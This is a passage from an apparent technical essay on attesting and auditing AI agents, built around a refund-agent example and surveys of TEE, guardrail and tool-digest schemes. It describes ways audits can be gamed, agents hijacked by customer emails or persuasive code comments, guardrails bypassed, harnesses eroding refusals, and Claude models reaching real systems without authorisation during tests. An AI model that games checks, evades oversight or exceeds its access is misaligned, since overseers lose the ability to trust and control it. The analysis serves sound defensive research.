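| Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.6% |

On these figures, the enclave costs about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The paper's headline ratio of 21.7 seems to compare the GPU with an ordinary CPU, which cost $2.61 per 100,000 tokens.

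This is slow but perhaps tolerable for an audit, which the provider runs only once per model. If the assessor's test of the refund agent took 300 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, the enclave would generate them in about 45 hours for $17.40. The enclave would be too slow to serve customers, who would wait nearly two minutes for a 200-token reply. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as small as fivefold on GPUs that support confidential computing.

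The gap in accuracy has several causes. Quantisation loses some information, the two set-ups allowed different amounts of context, and the 4-bit model often failed to answer in the required format. Its accuracy was 57.4% on the answers that the scoring program could read. The paper's text also gives 54.6% for the 16-bit model without explaining how this relates to the 58.9%, so I would not read much into the exact size of the gap.

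### Auditing one model and deploying another

Schnabl and colleagues added a preparation step because of the hardware limits. A TEE takes the full model M, quantises it to M_q, and signs the digests of both. The provider can then have M_q audited and deploy M. They say this lets the provider convince others that the audit of M_q is "a valid approximation" for M.

But premise 2 is supposed to rule out this kind of substitution. The signed pair of digests prevents the provider from deploying an unrelated model, because only M has a certified link to M_q. It doesn't show that M would have received the same score as M_q. The certificate now covers M_q, while the attestation covers M. The same mismatch would arise if the assessor had tested a later build of M1, except that here everyone can see how the two models are related.

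Whether the approximation is good enough depends on the property. In the prototype's results, the full model did better on MMLU, so the approximation would err in favor of a relying party that wanted a minimum level of knowledge. The full model did slightly worse on toxicity, by one reply in 500. Nobody knows in advance whether it will do better or worse on refunds.

A dishonest provider could also exploit the gap. Quantisation rounds numbers, so many full-precision models produce the same M_q, and an audit of M_q gives them all the same score. The provider could search among them for one that behaves badly at full precision but well after rounding. I don't know how hard this search would be, but the attestation doesn't prevent it.

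The obvious solution is to audit the model the shop will deploy. Schnabl and colleagues think a confidential GPU could run their unquantised test model, but they would still use the preparation step for a model too large for one such GPU. Alternatively, the shop could deploy M_q. The score would then apply to the running model again, but customers would get the weaker model.

### What a verdict means

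If all the digests match, the payment company knows that the running software received a particular verdict. It must then decide how much to conclude from that verdict. Imamura deliberately gives Verdict no universal meaning in the framework and leaves that decision to each relying party's policy.

A formal proof is the strongest kind of verdict because it covers every possible input, but it shows only that the software meets its specification. Suppose the auditor checks a proof that the shop's refund function never pays more than $50 in one call. The proof is correct, but the agent can still refund $400 on a single order by calling the function eight times, because whoever wrote the specification forgot to limit the total.

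Fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs and checks for failures, supports only the weaker claim that no failure occurred within the stated campaign. Suppose a programmer hides a back door in the refund code that opens for one 64-bit order number. A campaign of a billion random order numbers would have about a 1 in 18 billion chance of finding it. Fuzzers that use information about a program's branches can do much better than chance, but a clean result still depends on which parts of the program the fuzzer tested and for how long.

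Imamura also includes audits by AI models, with the auditor's prompt as part of the public configuration. These audits could find problems that no fixed rule describes. However, the shop writes the code that the model reads, and could add comments to persuade the model that a suspicious function is harmless. A human colleague might notice such comments in an ordinary audit, but here the source stays secret, so the payment company would have to rely on the model to resist them.

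A benchmark score describes a model's answers to particular items, as judged by a particular method. In Schnabl and colleagues' toxicity test, the enclave's model gave 12 toxic replies to 500 prompts. If the prompts were a random sample of what users send, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1.4% to 4.1%. The judge was a small language model, so "toxic" here means that this model flagged the reply. Repeating a test can also change the result. The same 4-bit model scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% on MMLU in three configurations. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the variation to randomness in how the model picks its words.

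Because of these differences, the auditor's evidence about the refund agent is strongest where it is needed least. The harness is ordinary code, so an auditor can prove properties of the $50 cap. But M1 decides whether an order qualifies, and for M1 the auditor has only test scores. An MMLU score is almost no evidence of how well M1 handles refunds. Even a well-designed refund test would leave open whether M1 does as well inside the assembled agent, and whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test.

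The sample also has to be large enough to support the claim. If M1 makes no errors in 300 randomly chosen conversations, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%. With 30 error-free conversations, the limit is about 10%. Both audits would produce a verdict of "no errors found", so the payment company should read Conf_Aud before the verdict.

### Choosing which audits to show

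The shop also decides which certificates to present, so it can run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones. Every certificate it shows will still be genuine. Imamura therefore warns that a verdict means only that a given audit produced these results under a given configuration, and that other audits may have failed. Relying parties should prescribe the audit they require rather than accept whatever verdict the developer offers.

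The payment company's policy would name a configuration and a threshold, accepting a certificate only if Conf_Aud is the company's own refund test and Verdict shows no wrong payout in 300 conversations. A shop that fails the refund test could then not send a certificate about offensive language instead, nor could it pick the easiest of several refund tests.

The shop could still take the prescribed test repeatedly. Suppose M1's true error rate is exactly 1%, which doesn't meet the requirement. M1 would still get through 300 random conversations without an error about 5% of the time. If the shop runs the test twenty times with new random conversations, the chance of at least one clean result is about 63%, and the payment company will see the certificate for that result. Fixing the conversations in advance doesn't solve the problem either, because the shop could keep adjusting M1 until it passed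 those 300, even if it still did badly on others.

A better arrangement is for the shop to commit to H(M1) before the payment company chooses the conversations. Haldar and colleagues' system worked somewhat like this, since the relying party sent its own test code to the machine. The payment company would also know how many times the shop had tried. But a shop deals with many companies, few of which will want to write and run a refund test for each new agent.

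Public records could let several parties share the work of checking code. Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues (2023) point out in *Why Should I Trust Your Code?* that users who can authenticate the code in a TEE still need evidence that it is trustworthy. Imamura describes their proposal as a public ledger of signed claims about source code, builds and reviews, which nobody could edit unnoticed. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest that auditors could add signed entries to such a ledger and link them to standards that regulators publish. A buyer could then look for failed audits as well as passed ones.

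A log shows only the failures that reach it. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the TEE publishes the score as soon as the test ends, which is much better than leaving publication to the provider. But the TEE's messages travel through a host that may belong to the provider. If the score leaves the TEE unencrypted, the host can read it and block a bad one. The provider can also change a single weight slightly, which gives the model a new digest with no failures recorded against it. To prevent this, an assessor would have to register developers and count their attempts.

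The record should cover the test as well as the results. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) shows how this could work for a public agency that uses a model to assess grant applications. When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a list of digests for the approved model, scoring rubric, prompt template and software, and stores the list in a public log so that it can't later claim it approved something else.

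The remaining conflict is that if everyone can read a test, providers can prepare for it. Imamura makes the audit configuration public, which lets the payment company judge its quality but also lets the shop train M1 on it. Schnabl and colleagues keep the test secret from both the provider and the user who relies on the score, while the auditor and a regulator agree on its contents. A regulator could publish the digest of a secret refund test in January, run every shop's agent against it during the year, then retire the test and publish it in December. Until then, the payment company would have to trust the regulator's claim that the test conversations were about refunds.

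## Which parts of an agent the measurement covers

Suppose the test was about refunds and the payment company's checks have all passed so far. The digest covers only M1 and the safety filter, so the shop can still alter the router, the email tool or the memory without changing the digest. Premise 3 requires the report to cover every part that shapes behaviour. Existing schemes for attesting agents each leave something out, and how much an omission matters depends on the property that was certified.

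### Who can measure each part

A TEE measures the software that it loads at launch. That software can then hash other files and add their digests to the report, as Schnabl and colleagues' server does with a model's weights. An operator who wanted broad coverage could have the platform sign something like

R = Sign_AK(m, n, H(k), H(weights), H(prompt), H(tools)),

where m is the measurement of the harness, n is the nonce and k is the connection's public key. Each extra digest is only as reliable as the harness code that computes it, and each needs its own reference value. Some parts of an agent suit this approach much better than others.

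| Part | Who can measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Whoever runs the model | An agent that calls a remote model never has the file |
| System prompt | The harness | The developer may want to keep it secret |
| Harness code, including the router | The platform that loads it | Code that arrives after launch needs separate measurement |
| Tool code | The machine that runs the tool | Many tools run on other companies' machines |
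| Tool descriptions | The harness | A tool may not do what its description says |
| Memory | The harness | It changes with every conversation |
| Permissions | The service that enforces them | The agent's own list may be out of date |
| Remote services | Their operators | They rarely provide evidence to customers |
| Environment | Nobody, in full | It includes people and networks as well as files |

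Memory is easy to hash, but the digest is hard to use because the assessor tested the refund agent without any memory. The only reference value is therefore the digest of an empty store, which the running agent would stop matching after one conversation.

Tool descriptions are on the list because they are part of the model's input. If the shop changed the refund tool's description from "pays a refund on a qualifying order" to "use this when a customer is upset", the code would stay the same, but M1 might call the tool far more often.

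Permissions are easier to handle in this example. The payment company carries out the refunds, so it can enforce the $50 limit itself and doesn't need evidence of it from the shop.

*Who Governs the Machine?* says current TEEs can attest a whole virtual machine, including the agent's runtime, model weights and execution context. They can, but the attestation report covers a prompt or weights loaded after launch only if the launched software hashes them.

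Ordinary identity credentials cover much less. SPIFFE, for example, is a standard for giving short-lived certificates to running programs. Before issuing one, its reference software checks properties such as the program's user account and the digest of its container image, the package of files it starts from. Otsuka and colleagues object that this "authenticates the container and not the content", and they make the same criticism of every current mechanism for authenticating agents. By content they mean the model's weights, its system prompt and the intent behind its next tool call. If the refund agent fetched its prompt from a database, the shop could change the prompt and keep the certificate.

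This is a fair criticism of identity credentials, but it combines two problems that need different solutions. Weights and prompts are data, so measured software can hash them, which would reveal a rewritten prompt. Otsuka and colleagues themselves describe a framework that puts a hash of the model's parameters into the agent's identity document. Intent can't be hashed, so broader measurement wouldn't reveal that a customer's email had persuaded M1 to ignore the returns policy. Every digest would stay the same, and the TEE would keep running the hijacked agent.

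### A measured filter around a private agent

A developer may be willing to publish a safety filter but not the agent behind it. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, designed a system for this situation. A guardrail is a filter that checks an agent's responses or tool calls, and they want users to be able to verify that a developer really runs the guardrail it advertises. The system works as follows:

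1. The platform loads an open-source wrapper program f into a TEE and records its measurement m. The wrapper contains the guardrail g and its settings.
2. The developer then loads the private agent A into the wrapper as a secret input. This does not change m.
3. A user sends a request x. The wrapper runs A, passes its inputs and outputs through g, and produces a response r. It can pass tool calls through g as well.
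4. The TEE signs a document that contains m and the digest d = Hash(x, r).
5. The user checks the signature, compares m with the value computed from the public code, and checks d against the request and response.

The user can conclude that this response to this request came through this guardrail code, but learns almost nothing about the agent itself. The measurement would be the same for a careful refund agent and for one prompted to refund anyone who mentions a lawyer.

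Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs tools and sends messages on its developer's behalf, and ran it on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The agent called GPT-5.1 as an outside service. The wrapper also used an outside service to call its content filter, Llama Guard 3, an eight-billion-parameter model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The enclave therefore measured the code that calls Llama Guard, but not Llama Guard itself. The wrapper can check a service's certificate to confirm that it has reached the genuine service, but Jin and colleagues leave the verifier to decide whether to trust that service.

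To test the implementation, they changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the agent's response in another 100. Verification failed every time, as it should, which shows that the hashes and signatures work. None of the tests altered the agent, because the design allows the developer to load any agent.

Running the guardrails and generating responses took 25% to 38% longer in the enclave than on an ordinary server. For one set of prompts, the average response time rose from 2.1 to 2.8 seconds, though individual times varied a lot. Signing added about 0.1 seconds, and a user could verify the result in about 5 milliseconds. The enclave needed a larger machine, which cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a basic server for the same agent. The added time and expense seem acceptable for an agent that moves money.

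The filter's accuracy is a bigger problem, because a response that it wrongly passed would still come with a valid proof. On examples from ToxicChat, Llama Guard missed 46% of unsafe content (a recall of 0.54), and about four in ten of the items it flagged were safe (a precision of 0.59).

Jin and colleagues therefore insist that nobody should interpret or advertise proof of guardrail as proof of safety. They worry about the guardrail's ordinary errors, and that a malicious developer could study its open-source code to find ways to get harmful responses past it. The unmeasured agent might also exploit a flaw in the wrapper, run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail without changing m. To make this much harder, they suggest accepting only prompts and other non-executable material as A. They also want verifiers to require guardrails that the research community has tested and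 recommends.

Even a perfect content filter would not address the refund agent's main risk, because the agent can issue a wrong refund with a polite and harmless message. With little extra work, the wrapper could also add a digest of A, combined with a secret random value, to the signed document. If the assessor had examined A privately and put the same digest in the certificate, the payment company could confirm that the agents matched without reading the prompt.

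### A digest of the tool list

An agent can gain new abilities without any change to its program. Many agents find tools while running, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is certified to write code and unit tests, then picks up a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its program file has not changed, so a TEE that measures only the program will produce the same measurement.

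Zhou's remedy is a capability-bound certificate, which includes a digest of the agent's tools:

H_cert = SHA-256(canonical({(sid_i, ver_i, h_i, P_i)})), for i = 1 to n.

Here sid_i is the identifier of tool i, ver_i is its version, h_i is a digest of the tool and P_i is its permissions. The function "canonical" puts the list into a standard order and format, so that the same tools always give the same digest. When the agent asks for access to something, the verifier computes the digest of the current list, H(t), and allows access only if

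H(t) = H_cert.

Any mismatch blocks access. The refund agent had two tools in the assessor's test and now has three, so the payment company would refuse its requests until somebody authorised the email tool.

The digest excludes memories and user preferences. Zhou separates tools and permissions, which determine what the agent can do, from context, which determines what it chooses to do. Tools change infrequently, and changes to them should need new authorisation. Context changes with every message, so a certificate that covered it would be useless within minutes. This division is sensible for access control, but a certificate about behaviour also depends on which actions the agent chooses. This check would miss the false claim that a customer planted in March. It would also miss a rewritten system prompt, because the certificate has no field for one. The certificate identifies the model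 only by provider, name and version.

For an open-source tool, h_i is a digest of the source code, and for a closed-source tool it is a digest of the public description (name, version and interface). Suppose the refund agent checks deliveries with a courier's tracking service, and the courier starts marking parcels as delivered when they leave the depot. The interface and the digest would stay the same, but the agent would start refusing refunds to customers whose parcels never arrived. Zhou acknowledges this weakness and suggests rerunning recorded requests to look for changes in behaviour.

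Some tools are also too general for a digest to be informative. If an agent has a tool that runs arbitrary code, the certificate correctly records this ability, but a verifier can't use the certificate to predict what code the agent will run. Even a complete list of narrow tools doesn't show what the agent might do by combining them.

Zhou tested a prototype on five agents that made real calls to Claude models, and staged seven attacks, including an added tool and a tool with altered code. The prototype detected all seven and raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs. OAuth, a common standard for authorising software, detected none of the attacks. The result suggests that the implementation works, but Zhou designed the attacks to break rules that the system checks.

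The scheme also depends on who supplies the current list, because in Zhou's verification procedure the verifier hashes a list it receives. If the shop compiles that list, it can leave out the email tool and get the old digest. The check is much stronger when every tool call passes through a gateway the verifier trusts, or when measured harness code compiles the list.

### Reports from the agent's own host

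*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) checks some of what Zhou leaves out. Before an agent acts, ATI compares the agent's model, one selected tool and a hash of the system prompt with approved values. Nguyen and Husain tested these checks in a simulated federation of universities' offices, using five agent models, five wordings of each attack and three repetitions.

| Change to the agent | Attack stopped before adding the check | Attack stopped with the check |
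|---|---|---|
| Different model | 0% | 100% |
| Poisoned web-search tool | 81% | 100% |
| Altered system prompt | 27% | 100% |

Before the check, attacks sometimes failed because the model refused to go along with them. That couldn't happen when the attack replaced the model itself. The substitute, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did the requested work, and nothing in its behavior revealed the change.

These are good results for accidental changes and clumsy attacks, but the checks are shallow. The model and tool checks together took 0.2 microseconds, too little time to hash a model's weights, so the model check can only have compared an identifier. ATI identifies the tool by its module and function name. If the comparison goes no further, a poisoned tool that kept both names would pass. ATI does not measure the program file, the container or the host machine. In the simulation, it checks only the first agent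 that a request reaches, so agents further along the chain can run anything.

The check also runs in the same process as the agent and relies on what the host reports. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that it cannot guarantee integrity against someone who controls the host. They have released a separate package in which the calling agent's host signs a report for the receiving organisation, but their results come from the simulation.

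With the package, the payment company would compare the shop's report with an approved configuration in the agent's identity token. The shop's own certificate authority issues that token, so a match would show only that the shop's account of the agent hadn't changed. The comparison could still catch an employee who changed the prompt without permission. To catch a change made by the shop itself, the payment company would need the assessor to sign the approved configuration and a TEE to produce the report.

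### Agents that call a remote model

Even an honest host with good hardware can't measure weights it doesn't have. Many agents consist of a small harness that sends each request to a model run by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. *VET Your Agent* assumes this arrangement and proposes collecting evidence about each exchange instead of measuring the whole agent.

It treats an agent as a core, which is the reasoning model, and a set of authorised tools. At step j the core reads the transcript so far, produces some text y_j and may call tools. The execution trace is the full record,

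τ = ((y_0, T_0), (y_1, T_1), …, (y_n, T_n)),

where T_j contains a triple (t, x, r) for each tool call at that step: the tool, its input and its result. A message is authentic if it appears in a valid trace, either as the core's text or as the input to a tool. The refund agent's instruction to pay $40 is an input to the refund tool, so the payment company could demand proof that it came from a valid trace.

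The payment company checks that proof by following the Agent Identity Document, which lists the agent's components and how to verify each one. A sample document for a trading agent specifies a dated version of GPT-4o, the address of the service, and digests of the functions that build requests and parse replies. It also gives the public key of a notary whose signature the verifier should expect. For a price feed, it specifies a committee of seven members that must agree on the data.

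If every component's proof is sound, so is the proof of the whole trace, but only against attackers that all the component proofs can withstand. One weak method can therefore weaken the proof of the whole trace.

*VET Your Agent* finds that the usual methods work poorly for a remote model:

- Hardware attestation would require the provider to run the model in a TEE and pass the evidence to its customers. Large services would have to change the systems that serve their models, and the shop can't make them do it. The usual dependence on the hardware vendor would also remain.
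- Succinct proofs, which are compact proofs of a computation and can be zero-knowledge, cost an estimated 100 to 10,000 times as much as the computation itself, and current systems only reach models of about GPT-2's size. Here too, the provider would have to generate the proof.
- Re-execution means that several parties repeat the computation and compare results. This multiplies the cost of every model call and requires identical outputs from identical inputs, which language models and live price feeds often don't give. It also offers no natural way to keep a private prompt from the parties that repeat the work.

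The alternative is to prove what passed over the connection. A Web Proof does this without requiring the provider to change anything. The agent's host and an independent notary carry out the TLS connection to the provider together, and neither can complete it alone. Only the host can read the messages, but the notary signs a commitment to the transcript. The host can later disclose selected parts of the transcript while keeping its access key or prompt hidden.

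Web Proofs made calls to five commercial models 16% to 77% slower for the first message. By the 32nd message, calls took 1.9 to 7.9 times as long as normal, because the host has to send the growing conversation through the shared connection each time. A faster option is to route requests through a TEE that attests to what it forwards. This added no more than 18% to the call time, but the TEE handles the messages in readable form. A demonstration trading agent used the TEE for public market data and Web Proofs for its calls to Claude Haiku 4.5. An authenticated trading decision took 5.8 seconds on average.

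A Web Proof shows that a particular service returned a particular reply, but not which model weights produced it. *VET Your Agent* assumes that remote services behave as specified. Without evidence from the provider, an outsider can only try to infer the model from its answers.

The host can also influence the result by suppressing traces it doesn't like, and the current design doesn't prevent old ones from being replayed. A shop that wanted to grant a particular refund could send the model the same request ten times and submit the one trace in which the model approved it, and every message in that trace would be authentic.

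### Coverage compared

The following table compares the four schemes, with VET in the form that its trading agent uses.

| Part | Proof of guardrail | Capability-bound certificate | ATI simulation | VET with Web Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No | Name and version only | Identifier only | No, only the service that replied |
| System prompt | No | No | Hash | If the host discloses it in the request |
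| Harness code | Wrapper and filter | No | No | Functions that build requests and parse replies |
| Tool code | No | Open-source tools | One tool, by name | No |
| Tool descriptions | No | Closed-source tools | No | If the host discloses them in the request |
| Memory | No | Excluded | No | If the host discloses it in the request |
| Permissions | Only rules in the filter | Yes | Separate rules at each tool call | No |
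| Remote services | Which ones the wrapper calls | Public description | No | Each exchange |
| Environment | No | No | No | No |

The entries in the table also differ in how strong their evidence is. Proof of guardrail uses a TEE to measure the wrapper, while ATI relies on the host to report truthfully, so a prompt hash from ATI is weaker evidence than its place in the table suggests.

The schemes are partly complementary. For the refund agent, the shop could run the harness in a TEE, have it hash the prompt and the full tool list, and use Web Proofs for any model it calls remotely. This would reveal the email tool and the router. The payment company would still have to decide what to do about memory. It could require the agent to start each refund decision with empty memory, which would restore the assessor's test condition but prevent the agent from remembering earlier decisions.

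A few designs aim for broader coverage from the start. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, describes a system called Omega that requires agents, base models, adapters and tools to be measured before they can influence execution. Adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a model's behaviour, are easy to forget. A shop could make the agent more generous by loading an adapter alongside M1, without changing M1's weight file.

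*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a system called AEGIS, which attests whether an agent's observed actions satisfy constraints derived from its authorised job. This approach does not need a complete list of the agent's parts, but somebody has to write constraints that capture the certified property.

### An environment that differed from its description

The environment is the hardest part to cover, and mistakes about it can be serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment, built by an outside partner, to the open internet.

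An attestation of the model, harness and instructions could have matched its reference values in all four cases. A hash can confirm that Claude received the intended instructions but not that they are true, so it would not have revealed the false statement about the internet.

It was also hard to establish afterwards which tests had been online. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, but later discovered that this set was incomplete. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public internet addresses, and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The wider search found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

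A direct check before each test would have taken much less effort. The harness could try to reach several outside addresses and refuse to start if any responded. Failed attempts wouldn't prove that the environment was isolated, since another route might be open, but they would be better evidence than a sentence in the prompt. The refund agent's environment includes its customers, and the shop can't run a similar check of whether they are as honest as the customers in the assessor's script.

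## Whether tested behaviour survives assembly into an agent

Suppose the shop's report now covers M1, the safety filter, the prompt, the tools and the router. The payment company knows which parts are running, but the assessor may have tested M1 on its own, with written questions about the returns policy. Premise 4 requires M1 to behave as well inside the refund agent as it did in that test. M1 has the same weights in both places, and only the surrounding system differs.

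Two studies from October 2026 tested the same models on the same questions with and without a harness. In one, two common harnesses hardly changed the average safety score. In the other, a model that refused almost every harmful request without a harness answered most of them in one particular harness.

### Six models in three harnesses

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, and registered the main hypotheses before collecting data. The benchmarks cover social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophancy, and whether a model refuses dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones (XSTest and OR-Bench). Each model answered directly and through three harnesses:

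- ReAct is a loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result, up to five times. The tools were a calculator, a text search over the question and a scratchpad.
- In the critic harness, a second copy of the model reviews the first answer for safety and accuracy, and the first copy may then revise it once.
- In map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls answer them, and a final call combines the answers.

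The comparison produced 60,112 scored answers. Models used directly gave safe answers 75.9% of the time, compared with 75.1% in ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% in map-reduce. Gringras had decided in advance to treat a harness as equivalent to direct use if its average was within 2 percentage points, and ReAct and the critic both met that criterion. Map-reduce lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.4 to 8.1.

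The averages conceal large differences between models. The last three columns show the change from direct use in percentage points.

| Model | Safe answers, direct use | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
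| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

Gemini's row leaves out sycophancy, because Gringras found that an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had answered those 2,000 requests.

The differences are widest on the sycophancy questions, in which a user reveals an opinion and then asks for the model's view. In map-reduce, the share of these questions on which Opus resisted the user's opinion fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's share rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average change across five models was 0.4 points, which would be a very poor estimate of the change in either model.

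An average can also hide opposite changes within one benchmark. Some BBQ questions come with a passage that contains the answer, while for others the correct response is that the answer can't be determined. The critic raised accuracy on the unanswerable questions from 96.8% to 98.6% but lowered it on the answerable ones from 84.9% to 67.9%. If the shop added a similar critic to the refund agent, the agent might make fewer wrong payouts but reject many more valid claims, and a certificate that counted only wrong payouts would record this as an improvement.

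### How much of the loss is measurement

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, but map-reduce usually leaves the answer options out of the sub-questions. Gringras recorded what each call received in 150 map-reduce runs. The call that splits the question received answer options in 75 runs, but only 8 of the 423 sub-question inputs contained any. For example, a call might have to say which of two people in a passage is forgetful without being given the option "can't be determined". The final call receives all the options, but it has to choose among them using answers that were mostly produced without them.

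To check this explanation, Gringras put the options back into every sub-question for 200 items from BBQ and TruthfulQA. Opus answered 189 safely when used directly, 157 in ordinary map-reduce and 186 with the options restored, so it recovered 91% of the loss. DeepSeek recovered 66%, Mistral 63% and GPT-5.2 40%. Llama 4 had lost 15 items and recovered none. The modified harness also included an instruction to consider the options, which could explain some of the recovery.

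A question's format can change a score considerably. In a separate experiment with five models, Gringras asked matched questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. From the multiple-choice to the open-ended form, the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion rose from 33.7% to 53.3%, and the share of safe answers on BBQ rose from 94.3% to 99.2%. A program read the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so these gaps combine the effects of format and scoring.

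Open-ended answers scored higher on all three safety benchmarks in this experiment, so a lack of answer options doesn't by itself make a model look unsafe. Map-reduce more plausibly lowers scores when the final call has to match free-form answers to options. Unreadable answers also lower scores, because the main analysis counts them as unsafe. Excluding them reduces Opus's loss on the multiple-choice benchmarks from 14.7 points to 10.7.

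Customers don't send the refund agent lettered options, so much of the 7.3-point loss would probably not carry over to it. But the same harness could lose other information. If it split "may this customer return opened headphones after 20 days?" into one question about headphones and another about deadlines, the rule about opened goods might not be included in either call. The agent would then wrongly issue the refund, and changing the scoring method would not fix that.

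Missing options also don't explain the swings on sycophancy, because the restoration test left those questions out. Gringras tentatively attributes the swings to what the models' sub-questions mentioned. When they mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, the final answer was sycophantic 74.6% of the time, against 60.3% otherwise. Opus mentioned them on half the questions and Llama 4 on a quarter. This analysis was exploratory and done after the fact, and it can't show that the mentions caused the sycophancy.

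The wording of a harness's prompts can affect an agent's behaviour more than the harness's structure does. Gringras compared chains that made the same four calls but gave different review instructions. A strict instruction to look for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. A strict instruction to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores in all six, by up to 18.7 points. An attestation of the harness therefore has to cover its internal prompts as well as its code.

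The design has one conflict of interest, because Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. With Opus 4.6 excluded from the results, the loss in map-reduce is 5.6 points, so the main finding doesn't depend on that model.

### Harmful requests in chemistry agents

In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested four GPT models on 50 harmful chemistry requests. They tested each model without a harness and in each of five harnesses that researchers built for scientific work. In the direct condition, they made each request plainly three times and counted a success if any reply gave harmful help. In the adaptive condition, an automated questioner revised each request based on earlier replies.

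The table gives the percentage of requests that obtained harmful help.

| Harness | GPT-5.2, direct | GPT-5.5, direct | GPT-5.5, adaptive | GPT-6-Luna, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| CACTUS | 4 | 8 | 60 | 24 |
| ChemToolAgent | 20 | 8 | 60 | 26 |
| Biomni | 24 | 14 | 56 | 28 |
| STELLA | 2 | 4 | 54 | 30 |
| DrugAgent | 72 | 50 | 38 | 8 |

The largest direct effect was for GPT-5.2 in DrugAgent, which rose from 2% to 72%. Those figures count the best of three tries, which makes the effect look somewhat larger, but the average per try still rose from 1.3% to 50.0%. The same model in STELLA stayed at 2%. Whether an assessor called GPT-5.2 safe in a harness would therefore have depended on which of the two they tested.

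The adaptive results for GPT-5.5 are striking, but the 2% baseline seems too low. Against the bare model, plain requests succeeded 4% of the time and one simple rewording succeeded 26% of the time, so the adaptive questioner did worse than methods that needed less effort. Lee and colleagues also ran the adaptive search only once for each combination because of its cost. Even so, a rise from 26% to between 38% and 60% would be a serious loss of safety.

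GPT-5.5 also judged all the replies, and no chemist checked whether the harmful answers would work. But a separate keyword count of refusals supports the main result. GPT-5.2 refused 98.7% of the direct requests on its own and 18.7% in DrugAgent.

Changes in ability don't predict these changes in safety. GPT-5.2 alone scored 62% on 50 difficult science questions. ChemToolAgent raised the score to 68% and also raised direct compliance to 20%, while STELLA raised the score to 76% and left compliance unchanged. In DrugAgent the score fell to 28%, so that agent may make the model worse at everything.

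Nobody yet knows which part of a harness causes the damage. Lee and colleagues removed some components and repeated the adaptive test with GPT-5.5. STELLA's result changed from 54% to 52% without its external tools and to 56% without its memory, while Biomni's changed from 56% to 60% without tools. The instructions and the order of calls are the obvious remaining possible causes. However, the components depend on one another, so removing one also changes how the rest of the harness works.

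### Why both studies can be right

The studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. Across the 20 pairings of harness and model in the chemistry study, direct compliance rose by 9.5 points on average, but the median rise was 1 point, and compliance stayed the same or fell in ten pairings. Gringras also found small average changes with large exceptions. Both sets of results are consistent with behaviour changing little in most combinations and a great deal in a few.

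The harnesses also differ. Gringras deliberately built simple ones, and both ReAct and the critic pass the whole question to the model. The chemistry harnesses are working research tools with their own instructions, written to make a model as helpful as possible to a chemist.

In the XSTest and OR-Bench set, 375 of the 500 requests are harmless, and a model loses points for refusing them. Map-reduce raised the average score on this set by 8.4 points, mainly because some models stopped refusing harmless requests. But Llama 4's refusals of the unsafe requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%, which is the kind of failure Lee and colleagues set out to find. A benchmark score can therefore improve while a model gets worse at refusing unsafe requests, which is what a relying party cares about.

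Finally, no questioner in the first study adapted to the model's replies, but some of the shop's customers will when they argue for a refund. The chemistry results therefore seem the better warning for the payment company, even though its agent has nothing to do with chemistry.

### Ability depends mostly on the model, unless the models are close

Researchers have much more data on how harnesses affect ability. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed public results for coding agents with a statistical model borrowed from educational testing:

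log-odds of solving a task = model + harness + pair − difficulty of the task.

Among runs where several models shared several harnesses, the model accounted for 81% of the variance in ability on SWE-bench Verified, the harness for 14%, and the pairing of the two for 5%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the shares were 91%, 5% and 4%. The pairing's share includes both the effect of a harness suiting one model better than another and noise between runs.

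These shares are uncertain. The SWE-bench figures come from 35 runs, and the interval for the harness's share is 2% to 39%. Across all 166 SWE-bench runs the split was 53%, 38% and 9%, but 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness, so the data can hardly separate the model's share from the harness's. Teams also chose their own combinations of model and harness, so none of the shares is a causal estimate.

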